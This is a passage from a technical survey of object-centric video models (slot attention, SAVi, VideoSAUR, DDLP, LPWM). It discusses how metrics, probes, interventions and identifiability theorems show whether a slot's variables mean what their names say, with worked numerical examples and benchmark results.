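Neither model reserves any part of a slot's vector for position. A person can still estimate where the blue ball is by averaging the coordinates of the pixels in its mask, but this gives the centre of the mask, which may not be the centre of the ball. Suppose the ball is a disc 20 pixels wide and something covers its right half. If the mask contains only the visible half, the average lies about 4 pixels to the left of the true centre. According to Weis and colleagues, none of the four models successfully produced masks that include the hidden part of an object.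 When the ball is completely hidden, there may be no mask to average.

Counting the slots with non-empty masks has a similar weakness. When a video contains fewer objects than the model has slots, OP3 tends to split a single object across several slots, so the count can be too high even when the redrawn frame looks right.

### How slot attention divides a frame

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention for still images in 2020. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, extended it to video in a model called SAVi. A convolutional network turns the frame into $N$ feature vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, one for each location on a grid, and adds information about where each location is. For simplicity, we can call these locations patches. The model also has $K$ slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$, each a vector of $D$ numbers. One update computes

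$$a_{n,i}=\frac{\exp\left(k(h_n)\cdot q(s_i)/\sqrt D\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(k(h_n)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt D\right)},\qquad u_i=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,i}\,v(h_n)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,i}}.$$

Here $k$, $q$ and $v$ are learned linear maps. The product of $k(h_n)$ and $q(s_i)$ scores how well patch $n$ matches slot $i$, and the softmax turns a patch's scores into shares $a_{n,i}$ that add up to 1 across the slots. The update $u_i$ averages the patches' content, weighted by slot $i$'s shares. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, then combines the update with the old slot.

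The following example has two slots and three patches, with invented scores that already include the division by $\sqrt D$.

| Patch | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red ball | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2, red ball | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3, blue ball | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Suppose $v$ turns a red patch into $(1,0)$ and a blue patch into $(0,1)$. Slot 1's shares add up to 1.73, of which 1.61 comes from red patches, so its update is $(0.93, 0.07)$. Slot 2's update is $(0.31, 0.69)$, so slot 1 is now mostly red and slot 2 mostly blue.

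Repeating the process makes the division sharper. Suppose the GRU replaces each slot with its update, and each new score is four times the dot product of the slot and the patch's content. Slot 1 then gets 0.92 of each red patch, up from 0.73 for patch 2, and slot 2 gets 0.92 of the blue one. Slots are said to compete for patches because a larger share for one slot leaves less for the other. In ordinary cross-attention, the softmax runs over the patches instead, so both slots could concentrate on the red ball and ignore the blue one.

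A slot has no equivalent of a presence variable because the formula divides the update by the slot's total share. A slot with a share of 0.01 in each of the three patches would still receive their plain average at full strength, so the update itself doesn't record how little of the frame the slot accounts for.

### Carrying slots from frame to frame in SAVi

SAVi alternates between correcting its slots with the current frame and predicting them for the next one:

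$$\hat s_{t,i}=\mathrm{GRU}(u_{t,i},s_{t,i}),\qquad (s_{t+1,1},\dots,s_{t+1,K})=\mathrm{Predictor}(\hat s_{t,1},\dots,\hat s_{t,K}).$$

The predictor is a transformer layer in which every slot can attend to all the others, so it can represent interactions such as collisions. Its output is the starting point for slot attention on the next frame, and this is all that links an object to its slot over time. For example, a slot that held the red ball at time $t$ starts the next frame with a description of a red ball, so it should match the red patches better than any other slot does.

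The order of the slots is arbitrary. If we swapped slots 2 and 5 in every frame, SAVi would redraw exactly the same video. So finding the red ball in slot 2 in one video doesn't help us predict which slot will hold a red ball in another.

SAVi redraws a frame by decoding each slot into an image and a mask, applying a softmax so that the masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and summing the images weighted by their masks. Kipf and colleagues first trained it to do this without labels on simple synthetic scenes. They measured the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), which compares the model's grouping of object pixels over a whole video with the true grouping and corrects for chance. SAVi scored 92.8%, while slot attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%.

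For more realistic scenes, they changed the training signal to optical flow, which describes how each pixel moves between frames. They also gave the model hints about the first frame, such as each object's centre. A small network converts these coordinates into the initial slot vectors, so even a position that a person typed in isn't kept in a fixed place where they could look it up later.

### Redrawing features instead of pixels

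Textured video is difficult for models that learn by reconstructing pixels. When Weis and colleagues filled their moving shapes and backgrounds with pieces of photographs, none of the models they could test learned the objects' outlines. The models often used several slots for one object or for the background, and they mostly divided the image where the colour changed.

VideoSAUR, which Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius introduced in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023), has a different target, the patch features of a pretrained image network. This network learned from unlabelled pictures and stays frozen while VideoSAUR trains. It turns each frame into a grid of features, which tend to be similar for patches with similar content. Slot attention groups the features into slots, starting from the previous frame's slots as in SAVi,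 and a decoder has to recover the features from the slots.

The decoder also has to predict motion. For patch $i$ in the current frame and patch $j$ in a frame $k$ steps later, let $A^{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of their features. VideoSAUR's target is the distribution

$$P^{ij}=\frac{\exp(A^{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{m:\,A^{im}\ge 0}\exp(A^{im}/\tau)}\quad\text{if }A^{ij}\ge 0,\qquad P^{ij}=0\text{ otherwise}.$$

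The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target concentrates on the best match. If a patch of the red ball has similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 to three later patches and $\tau$ is 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0. The patches of a ball usually move together, so predicting their destinations takes less information when one slot holds the whole ball than when several slots each hold a mixture of things.

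On YouTube-VIS, a collection of varied real videos, VideoSAUR scored 39.5 on FG-ARI over six-frame clips. SAVi scored 11.1 and STEVE, a slot model that reconstructs discrete image codes, scored 20.0. Both earlier models scored lower than dividing the frame into a fixed pattern of blocks, which scored 24 and uses no information from the video. Zadaianchuk and colleagues describe VideoSAUR as the first object-centric video model that scales to such unconstrained data.

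VideoSAUR's slots are harder to inspect than SAVi's. Its decoder outputs feature vectors rather than an image, so a person cannot check a ball's colour or shape by looking at the reconstruction. The masks still show which patches a slot covers, but the slot stores position, size and appearance in a single vector whose entries are unlabelled.

### Named positions again: Loci and particles

Some later designs kept explicit positions, while others moved to general vectors. Loci, a slot model from 2023, gives each slot separate codes for location and appearance, so an object's position is again stored in a known part of the slot.

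In *DDLP*, Daniel and Tamar (2023) presented a video predictor based on particles. A particle is a kind of slot attached to a point in the frame. It stores horizontal and vertical position, width, height, depth, transparency and a short appearance code. In their model for videos of three bouncing balls, the appearance code has 3 numbers, so six of a particle's nine numbers are named. By comparison, SlotFormer, a slot-based predictor that they trained on traffic videos, had 128 unnamed numbers per slot.

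DDLP finds its particles by dividing the first frame into patches. A small network produces a heat map for each patch, and a softmax turns it into probabilities $H(i,j)$ that add up to 1. The proposed horizontal position is the average coordinate under these probabilities,

$$\mu_x=\sum_i x_i\sum_j H(i,j),$$

and the vertical position follows in the same way. DDLP keeps the proposals whose heat maps are most concentrated, because a sharp peak often marks an object. Further networks shift each point towards the object's centre, estimate the other named variables and encode the region around the point.

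The decoder turns each appearance code into a small image with its own mask, and a spatial transformer pastes it at the stored position and scale. Where particles overlap, their depths determine the mixture. Let $m_i$ be particle $i$'s mask value at a pixel, multiplied by its transparency variable, for which 1 means fully visible. With depth $d_i$ and the logistic function $\sigma$, the particle's weight is

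$$w_i=\frac{m_i\,\sigma(-d_i)}{\sum_j m_j\,\sigma(-d_j)}.$$

If the red ball has depth −3, the blue ball has depth 3 and both are fully visible, the overlap is 95% red and 5% blue. AIR and SQAIR would draw the overlap magenta. A separate decoder draws the background.

The transparency variable replaces the presence variable. It can have any value between 0 and 1, so the model can be trained with ordinary gradients, without a special estimator such as VIMCO. But to get a count, a person has to decide how visible a particle must be to be considered present.

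To keep each particle on the same object, DDLP searches for it in the next frame near its previous position, using a map of how well the old and new image regions match. On the bouncing balls, the error in predicted positions, summed over ten frames, was 0.149 with this tracking and 2.736 without it. But the tracking assumes that objects move only a little between frames and that the set of objects is fixed. Daniel and Tamar report that DDLP misses objects that appear partway through the input frames and does not account for camera movement.

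Explicit positions also make the model easy to edit. Daniel and Tamar moved an object's particle in the first four frames and let DDLP predict the rest, which produced different collisions. They presented these as examples and did not measure how accurate the altered predictions were.

### Particles that stay near their patches

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removes the tracking step to handle more varied video. Its model, LPWM, stores the same named variables as DDLP but keeps one particle for every patch in every frame. Each particle can move only within a region around its patch. When an object leaves that region, its features pass to a nearby particle.

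This makes it easier for new objects to appear, but a particle no longer stays with one object. As the red ball rolls across the frame, different particles represent it in turn, and a particle near the middle may represent the red ball in one frame and the blue ball a few frames later. Daniel and colleagues write that LPWM preserves particles' identities, but by a particle's identity they mean the patch it came from. To follow a ball, a person would have to match particles between frames.

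LPWM makes uncertainty easier to locate than in Denton and Fergus's frame-level model. For each particle, it has a separate set of seven random variables, called a latent action, that represents the particle's next change. It predicts the distribution of these variables from the past, so someone could compare the spread for particles near the red ball with the spread for those near the blue one.

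In either model, a particle may not correspond to one whole object. Daniel and colleagues say the most reliable particles tend to mark objects or parts of objects, and a large truck can produce proposals in several patches. The DDLP paper acknowledges that videos with objects of very different sizes would require patches at several scales. Objects in the same patch can also share a single proposal, because each patch proposes only one point. If a patch contains two small balls at −0.2 and 0.2 and its heat map gives them equal probability, the proposed position is 0, in the empty space between them. Later steps may move the particle onto one ball, or its box may grow to include both.

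LPWM discourages splitting an object across several particles by penalizing the sum of the squared transparency variables. Three fully visible particles on one ball add 3 to this sum, while a single particle adds 1. According to Daniel and colleagues, the penalty prevents a trivial solution in which every particle stays visible at the centre of its patch. It makes particles more likely to match objects, but the model does not enforce this. The depth variable sets the order of drawing and need not correspond to real distance from the camera.

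### What a person can read from each design

As these models moved towards real video, they mostly replaced explicit variables with general vectors. One likely reason is that explicit variables rely on assumptions about boxes, sizes and motion that can fail on new data. SQAIR failed when digits were 30% smaller, and Tracking-by-Animation performed poorly when objects varied in size. A slot with a free-form mask needs fewer such assumptions, and a pretrained image network helps it handle texture.

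LPWM is evidence that named variables can also work on some real footage. Daniel and colleagues compared it with a model that had the same architecture and number of parameters but stored unnamed features for fixed patches instead of explicit positions. They used Fréchet video distance, which measures how far a set of generated videos is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. On robot videos with language instructions, LPWM scored 47.8 and the patch model 146.9. On another robot dataset, without instructions, their scores were almost equal, at 163.9 and 164.4. LPWM still depends on small camera movements and recurring kinds of scene, and it has not replaced VideoSAUR's general vectors on varied online video.

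No model in the table below has an explicit variable for identity. At best, identity follows from an object staying in the same slot or particle. "From masks" means a person can estimate the quantity from the regions the model draws, without training a readout.

| Design | Identity | Position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQAIR, SCALOR, Tracking-by-Animation | From slot order | Explicit | Explicit, from presence variables |
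| ViMON, OP3 | From slot order | From masks, or decoded from the slot vector | From masks, if each object has one slot |
| Slot attention on separate frames | Must be matched between frames | From masks, or decoded from the slot vector | From masks, if each object has one slot |
| SAVi, VideoSAUR | From slot order within one video | From masks, or decoded from the slot vector | From masks, if each object has one slot |
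| Loci | From slot order | Explicit | From masks, if each object has one slot |
| DDLP | From particle order, through tracking | Explicit for each particle | From transparency, if each object has one particle |
| LPWM | Must be matched between frames | Explicit for each particle | From transparency, if each object has one particle |

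## What counts as evidence that a variable means what its name says?

A variable called "horizontal position" may store the position of the blue ball, the position of another object, or no object's position. The table lists four kinds of evidence that can support the name, from weakest to strongest, for a slot that is supposed to hold the blue ball.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
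|---|---|---|
| The architecture names the variable | Doubt about where to look | The value may be wrong, as it is before training |
| The value agrees with the ball's true position | A variable that is random, stuck or attached to the red ball | The variable may track something else that moves with the ball |
| A probe can read the ball's position from this variable and from no other, and can read nothing else from it | Codes that mix objects or properties | The model may ignore the variable |
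| Changing the variable moves the ball and alters nothing else | A variable that the decoder ignores or uses for something else | A planner or policy may rely on other variables |

A variable's agreement with the true values is weak evidence of what it means when several things in a video move together. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a variable that stored the paddle's height would match the ball's height almost perfectly. SAVi and VideoSAUR have no variable named "position" to compare with the true positions, so the evidence about their slots has to come from masks, probes and interventions.

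### Comparing boxes and masks with the truth

Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) compares a model's boxes or masks with labelled objects. In each frame, the scoring program matches every true object to at most one prediction that overlaps it enough. It then counts errors over the whole video:

$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false positives}+\text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects, added up over frames}}.$$

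Two balls in ten frames make 20 true objects. A model that misses the blue ball in three frames and once draws a box around empty background scores $1-4/20=0.80$. A second model finds both balls in every frame but swaps their slots halfway through. Each ball switches once, so it scores $1-2/20=0.90$, although both slots hold the wrong ball for half the video. With one such swap in 100 frames, it would score 0.99. Judging identity therefore requires the number of switches as well as the total score.

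To calculate the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), we count pairs of object pixels. Let $S$ be the number of pixel pairs that share both a ball and a slot, $A$ the number that share a ball, $B$ the number that share a slot and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{FG-ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N}.$$

The term $AB/N$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. Suppose each ball covers four pixels, and slot 1 takes the whole red ball and one blue pixel, while slot 2 takes the other three blue pixels. Then $S=9$, $A=12$, $B=13$ and $N=28$, and the score is 0.49. Misplacing one pixel out of eight lowers the score by about half because the balls are so small.

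FG-ARI leaves out every pixel that is background in the true labels, so it does not penalize masks that spill into the background. In a frame with a red ball and a blue ball, slot 1 could take the red ball and half the background, and slot 2 the blue ball and the other half. FG-ARI would still be 1, the maximum. This helps explain how a fixed pattern of blocks could beat two trained models on YouTube-VIS.

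Mean best overlap (mBO) does penalize spill. It takes each true object's highest intersection over union (IoU) with any predicted mask and averages these values over the objects. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the red ball's mask covers its four pixels and four background pixels, and the blue ball's mask covers three of its four pixels and nothing else, their IoUs are 4/8 and 3/4, and mBO is 0.625. The masks that split the background in half would score about 0.003. But mBO penalizes merging less than FG-ARI does. One slot that covers both balls and no background gets an mBO of 0.5, because the same mask is the best match for each ball, while its FG-ARI is 0.

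Both scores can be computed on each frame separately or on the whole video, but only the video version is evidence about identity. If a model separates the balls perfectly in each of two frames but swaps their slots in between, FG-ARI is 1 for each frame and −0.07 for the two frames together.

### What a probe can read, and from where

Masks reveal nothing about the numbers inside a slot. To test those, a researcher can train a probe on labelled frames and measure its errors on new ones. For a position $y$ and a prediction $\hat y$, the usual score is

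$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average true position. If the ball is at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the probe predicts −0.4, 0 and 0.4, then $R^2=1-0.02/0.5=0.96$. If the ball is at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and the probe is wrong by the same amounts, $R^2$ is 0. A score therefore means little without the range of movement.

A probe can also correct errors that would mislead a person reading the variable directly. If a position variable is always 0.2 too high, the probe learns to subtract 0.2 and reaches an $R^2$ of 1. Reading the variable directly gives an $R^2$ of 0.76 in the first example. For explicit variables, the error of the direct reading is the better test.

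The third row of the table also requires that the slot reveal nothing about other objects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a slot identifiability score. They trained nonlinear probes to predict each object's properties from each slot, then matched slots to objects. A slot's score is its $R^2$ for the matched object minus its highest $R^2$ for any other object. A slot that predicts the blue ball with an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the red ball with 0.30 scores 0.65. The test needs objects that move independently. If the balls always approach each other at the same speed, even a slot that encodes only one ball will predict the position of the other.

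Properties can mix within a slot too. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores for this, often called DCI. They train one regressor per property and record $R_{ij}$, the importance of code variable $i$ for predicting property $j$. With $K$ properties and $M$ code variables,

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i}\tilde P_{ij}\log_M \tilde P_{ij}.$$

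Here $P_{ij}$ is $R_{ij}$ divided by the total for variable $i$, and $\tilde P_{ij}$ is $R_{ij}$ divided by the total for property $j$. A variable's disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 when it helps predict only one property. A property's completeness, $C_j$, is 1 when only one variable helps predict it. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower is better, although some later papers reverse the scale so that higher is better. The overall disentanglement score gives little weight to variables that predict nothing.

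Take two properties, the horizontal positions $a$ and $b$ of two balls:

| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ in separate variables | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ in one variable, $b$ spread equally over two | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |

All three codes contain the same information, but only the first has one variable for each ball. A completeness score below 1 is not always a fault. Eastwood and Williams point out that an angle lies on a circle, so a model whose variables lie on a line may need several variables to represent it, such as its sine and cosine.

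The scores also depend on the regressor. Eastwood and Williams tested codes for pictures of a teapot with varying colour and orientation. With a linear regressor, a standard VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 and an error of 0.37, while another model, InfoGAN, had 0.75 and 0.23. With random forests, which can fit curves, disentanglement rose to 0.86 for the VAE and 0.91 for InfoGAN, but the VAE now had the lower error, 0.09 against 0.13. The VAE's code held more information than InfoGAN's, but the information was harder to extract. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later added a score for ease of use, based on how much capacity a predictor needs.

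### Controls for probes

A probe may score highly even if the model's training contributed little. If a frame contains one white ball of constant size on a black background, the ball's horizontal centre is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a linear probe can read it exactly from the raw image. The total brightness gives the number of identical balls, provided they do not overlap. An untrained network may preserve enough of the image for the same readouts to work, so a fair test is to run the same probe on an untrained copy and report the difference in scores.

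A probe may also be accurate because of what it learned in training rather than what the variable encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this in probes of language models. The researchers gave each word the same random label wherever it occurred and trained the probe to predict these labels, which it could only do by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 25 points, while one with 92% and 20% has 72 and is more convincing. For moving digits, a researcher could assign a random "position" to each handwritten digit image and keep it in every video where that image appears.

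When Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. One layer of the language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity, so the control showed a difference that the comparison with random features had missed.

Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes ran on a random model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this one, because the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, unlike in a real language task. These objections suggest that high selectivity only makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy. The survey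 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Random labels also do not catch every shortcut. If the balls always cross in the middle of the video, a probe for "the blue ball is hidden" can succeed by reading the frame number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could predict success from a state's place in the text. Its control shuffles the true labels among states at the same place, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The equivalent for video is to shuffle the labels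 among different videos at the same frame number.

None of these controls can show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Brady and colleagues found that slots in three kinds of object-centric image model contained information about other objects as well as their own. They suspect that the decoders don't use this extra information, which would explain why the masks can still look clean.

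### Changing the variable

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses a variable, but it is convincing only if the model could have failed the test. In SQAIR, the spatial transformer ensures that changing the position variable moves the glimpse, even before training. Training has to make the glimpse contain the whole blue ball and nothing else. Agreement between the position variable and the ball's true position is therefore more informative for SQAIR than an intervention on that variable. A successful intervention is much stronger evidence for a general slot vector, because nothing in the architecture guarantees the result.

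With synthetic videos, a researcher can also run the test in the other direction, by rendering the scene again with the blue ball slightly further right and checking which variables change. This separates an object's position from properties that usually vary with it, as the paddles' positions vary with the ball's in Pong.

High probe scores do not guarantee that changing a variable will affect only the concept it is named for. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on two language models with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The features had high disentanglement scores, meaning that most of them were sensitive to a single concept. The researchers then raised the best feature for each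 concept to five times its usual maximum and divided the change in that concept by the summed changes in all unrelated ones. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the combined side effects tended to be larger than the intended effect.

Such a large push may exaggerate the side effects, and language models differ greatly from video models with a decoder for each slot. But the experiment shows that interventions can still be necessary when DCI scores are high.

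### Why training data cannot fix the meaning

Researchers need these tests because the training objective cannot establish what a variable means, however much data there is. The rotated code $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ showed this for Gaussian positions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises in any model with two or more independent latent variables. There are infinitely many ways to mix the variables so that every new one depends on every old one, while the distribution of the latents stays the same. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images with the same probabilities, so unlabelled images provide no evidence for the original variables over the mixed ones.

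The result does not require Gaussian variables. Suppose the two balls' positions are uniform between −1 and 1. We can convert each position to the Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. Positions of 0.5 and −0.2 then become 0.23 and 0.49. Over many frames the new numbers are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both balls. The proof assumes independent latent variables, though a longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

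A learning method could still tend to produce disentangled codes in practice, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the models with good disentanglement. All the models used one code for the whole image and were trained on still pictures. Locatello and colleagues suggest that the order of frames in a video might help.

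The theorem allows clean codes if the model has built-in assumptions that match the data. SQAIR's spatial transformer provides one by using the position variables directly to place each glimpse. Scrambled values would put the glimpse in the wrong place, and there is no learned layer in between to unscramble them. AIR's appearance code, by contrast, is 50 numbers with a standard Gaussian prior that go straight into a learned decoder. Rotating the code leaves the prior unchanged, and the decoder can learn to undo the rotation, so training does not favor the original code over the rotated one. A single appearance number therefore need not mean anything by itself.

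### Assumptions that do fix it

Brady and colleagues proved that slots can be identified without labels under two assumptions about how scenes produce images. The first, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. The second, irreducibility, is that the parts of an object share information. More precisely, however we divide an object, describing small changes to the whole takes fewer numbers than describing them part by part. Suppose a ball has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a brightness. Small changes to each half take three numbers to describe, but changes to the whole ball also take only three. Two separate balls take three each and six together, so the pair is not irreducible.

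Suppose an encoder loses no information and its decoder lets each pixel depend on at most one slot. The theorem then guarantees that every slot describes exactly one object. If a slot covered part of the red ball and part of the blue one, it would need full descriptions of both, which take six numbers, but a slot holds only three. Without both full descriptions, the model would have to lose information or let a second slot affect the same pixels, and the assumptions exclude both.

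The guarantee covers only which object a slot describes. Position and colour may still be mixed inside the slot, and the order of the slots is arbitrary. The assumptions also fail for translucent objects and for the two crossing balls, where pixels at the edge of an overlap depend on both balls. Most real models also have more numbers per slot than the theorem allows.

Brady and colleagues tested how well the theory holds in practice. They measured violations of compositionality by multiplying each pixel's sensitivities to each pair of slots and summing the products. A pixel with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 adds 1 to the sum, and a pixel sensitive to only one slot adds nothing. On artificial data, all the models that kept both this sum and the reconstruction error low recovered the true slots. Slot attention and two other designs showed the same tendency on images of two to four simple shapes,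 although none of them is trained directly for compositionality. A follow-up, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), states the guarantee only for the part of the latent space that training covers, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to new combinations of objects.

*LINSLOT* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) gives a result about the properties inside a slot, starting where Brady and colleagues' result ends. It assumes that a slot is a sum of contributions from separate attributes, such as colour, shape and position, plus noise. Each attribute has its own block of numbers, drawn from a mixture of Gaussians with one component for each typical value, such as red or blue. If the slots are already correct and some technical conditions hold, the blocks are determined up to their order and a shift and rescaling of their values.

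The argument depends on counting mixture components. If colour has 8 components and shape has 3, a block that combined them would need 24. That block could be mistaken for a single attribute only if some attribute had 24 components, and one of the conditions excludes such coincidences. A mixture suits colours better than positions, which vary continuously. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in finding the slots. Gandhi and colleagues leave video and a proof for the whole pipeline to future work.

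They did check the additive assumption, which predicts that changing an object from red to blue shifts its slot in the same direction whatever its shape. They estimated each shift twice, from different objects, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On three sets of synthetic scenes, the similarity was between 0.56 and 0.75 for the same change and between 0.15 and 0.22 for different changes. On more realistic scenes, it was only 0.22 for the same change and 0.10 for different changes. They also intervened by adding such a shift to another object's slot and decoding the result. This changed the intended property in the examples they show, but they give no success rate.

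LinSlot also illustrates that mask quality says little about how well a model separates attributes. In one comparison, the full model had a disentanglement of 0.97 and an FG-ARI of 0.91. Without two of its training steps, its FG-ARI was slightly better, at 0.93, but its disentanglement was only 0.76.

### Whether the usual scores predict usefulness

Two papers from 2026 test whether models with better masks are also more useful, and reach different conclusions. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slot models for photographs to a language model, using a small network to translate seven slots into the language model's input format. They trained this network and the language model on image descriptions and instructions, then asked questions about new images. As controls, they replaced the slots with random noise or with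 196 patch features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network.

On one set of questions, the language model answered 38.2% correctly with noise, 57.8% with DINOv2 and between 49.7% and 53.9% with slots. The noise control matters because a language model can often guess the right answer. On yes-or-no questions about hypothetical changes to an image, the smaller of the two language models did best with noise, at 71.4%.

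Mask quality predicted these results poorly. FT-DINOSAUR, which adjusts its image network during training, had the best masks of four models, with a mean IoU of 34.5%, but the lowest accuracy on general questions, 61.0%. DINOSAURv2, which keeps its image network frozen, had a mean IoU of 27.3% and an accuracy of 63.8%. Singh and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.2 between mask quality and accuracy. With only four models, the negative correlation is due entirely to FT-DINOSAUR, because the other three rank in the same order on both measures. In a comparison of eight models, the correlation was weak but positive, at 0.35 with one language model and 0.50 with the other.

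Attribution-aware grounded accuracy measures whether correct answers come from the right slots. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores the overlap between the objects in question and the slots that most affected the answer. For example, if the question is about the blue ball and the most influential slot overlaps it with an IoU of 0.4, a correct answer scores 0.4. DINOSAURv2 answered 66.3% of the questions correctly but scored 11.9% on this measure, and the best model scored 15.9%. So the language model often seems to get its answers from slots other than the one on the object. The measure estimates influence from gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, and a different way of estimating influence gave even lower scores. Removing a slot and asking the question again would test that slot's influence more directly.

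Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues found a much closer link in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026). They took copies of one slot model, SlotContrast, from different stages of its training and trained the same kind of world model on each. A planner then used each world model to push a T-shaped block to a target. Across these copies, planning success correlated with the video version of FG-ARI at 0.96 and with mBO at 0.94.

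Part of the explanation is how the planner works. It looks for actions that minimise the distance between predicted and desired slots,

$$J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat z_k-z_{k,\text{goal}}\rVert^2,$$

comparing slot 1 with slot 1, slot 2 with slot 2 and so on. If two objects trade slots, the distance is large even when the scene already looks like the goal. A model that keeps objects in the same slots therefore helps the planner directly. But many things improve together as a network trains, so the correlation cannot show that better masks caused the better plans.

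The choice of slot model had a smaller effect. The planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials with the fully trained SlotContrast and in 74.7% with VideoSAUR, whose slots split objects and mixed them with the background. Giving the world model the agent's own position and training it to predict hidden slots from the others compensated for these poorer slots, raising the success rate with VideoSAUR to 85.3%.

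In a second task, where a robot arm moved a small cube, the link was weaker, and plans soon stopped improving as mask scores rose. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the arm, which dominates both scores because it is large and easy to separate from the background. The cube hardly affects the scores, although the task depends on it.

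## Does a slot stay with the same object?

A planner that compares slot 1 in a predicted scene with slot 1 in the goal needs both slots to hold the same object. Kosiorek and colleagues illustrated SQAIR's tracking with coloured boxes but did not count identity switches. Weis and colleagues ran the first controlled test of later models. They used the same synthetic videos and scoring for every model, and trained each one three times with different random seeds.

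### A common test for four models

The benchmark has four datasets. The simplest is Sprites-MOT, in which flat shapes move in straight lines over a black background and may enter or leave the frame. Video Objects Room shows up to four motionless cubes and spheres while a camera moves through a 3D room. Video Multi-dSprites (VMDS) contains one to four randomly coloured sprites that follow curved paths and can cover each other. A textured version of VMDS fills the sprites and the background with pieces of photographs.

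Seven extra test sets each change one thing about VMDS. One has heavy occlusion, one has sprites of a single colour, one has only small sprites and one has only large ones. In the other three, sprites gradually change colour, change size or rotate, which they never do in the training videos.

A predicted mask matches a true object if their intersection over union is above 0.5. Besides MOTA, Weis and colleagues report the percentages of objects that are mostly detected and mostly tracked, both of which ignore false positives. An object is mostly detected if the model finds it in at least 80% of the frames where it is visible, and mostly tracked if the model does so without an identity switch.

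The table gives average MOTA in per cent. The last row is MONet, the still-image model that ViMON extends, applied to each frame separately.

| Model | Sprites-MOT | Video Objects Room | VMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViMON | 92.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| OP3 | 89.1 | 65.4 | 91.7 |
| SCALOR | 94.9 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Tracking-by-Animation | 79.7 | not applicable | 54.5 |
| MONet | 70.2 | 37.0 | 49.4 |

On VMDS, the two models with unconstrained slot vectors, ViMON and OP3, beat the two with explicit positions and depths. SCALOR leads on Sprites-MOT, where the objects are all about the same size. Training was sometimes unreliable, which the averages don't show. Two of the three Tracking-by-Animation runs on Sprites-MOT scored about 90%, and the third scored 58.4%.

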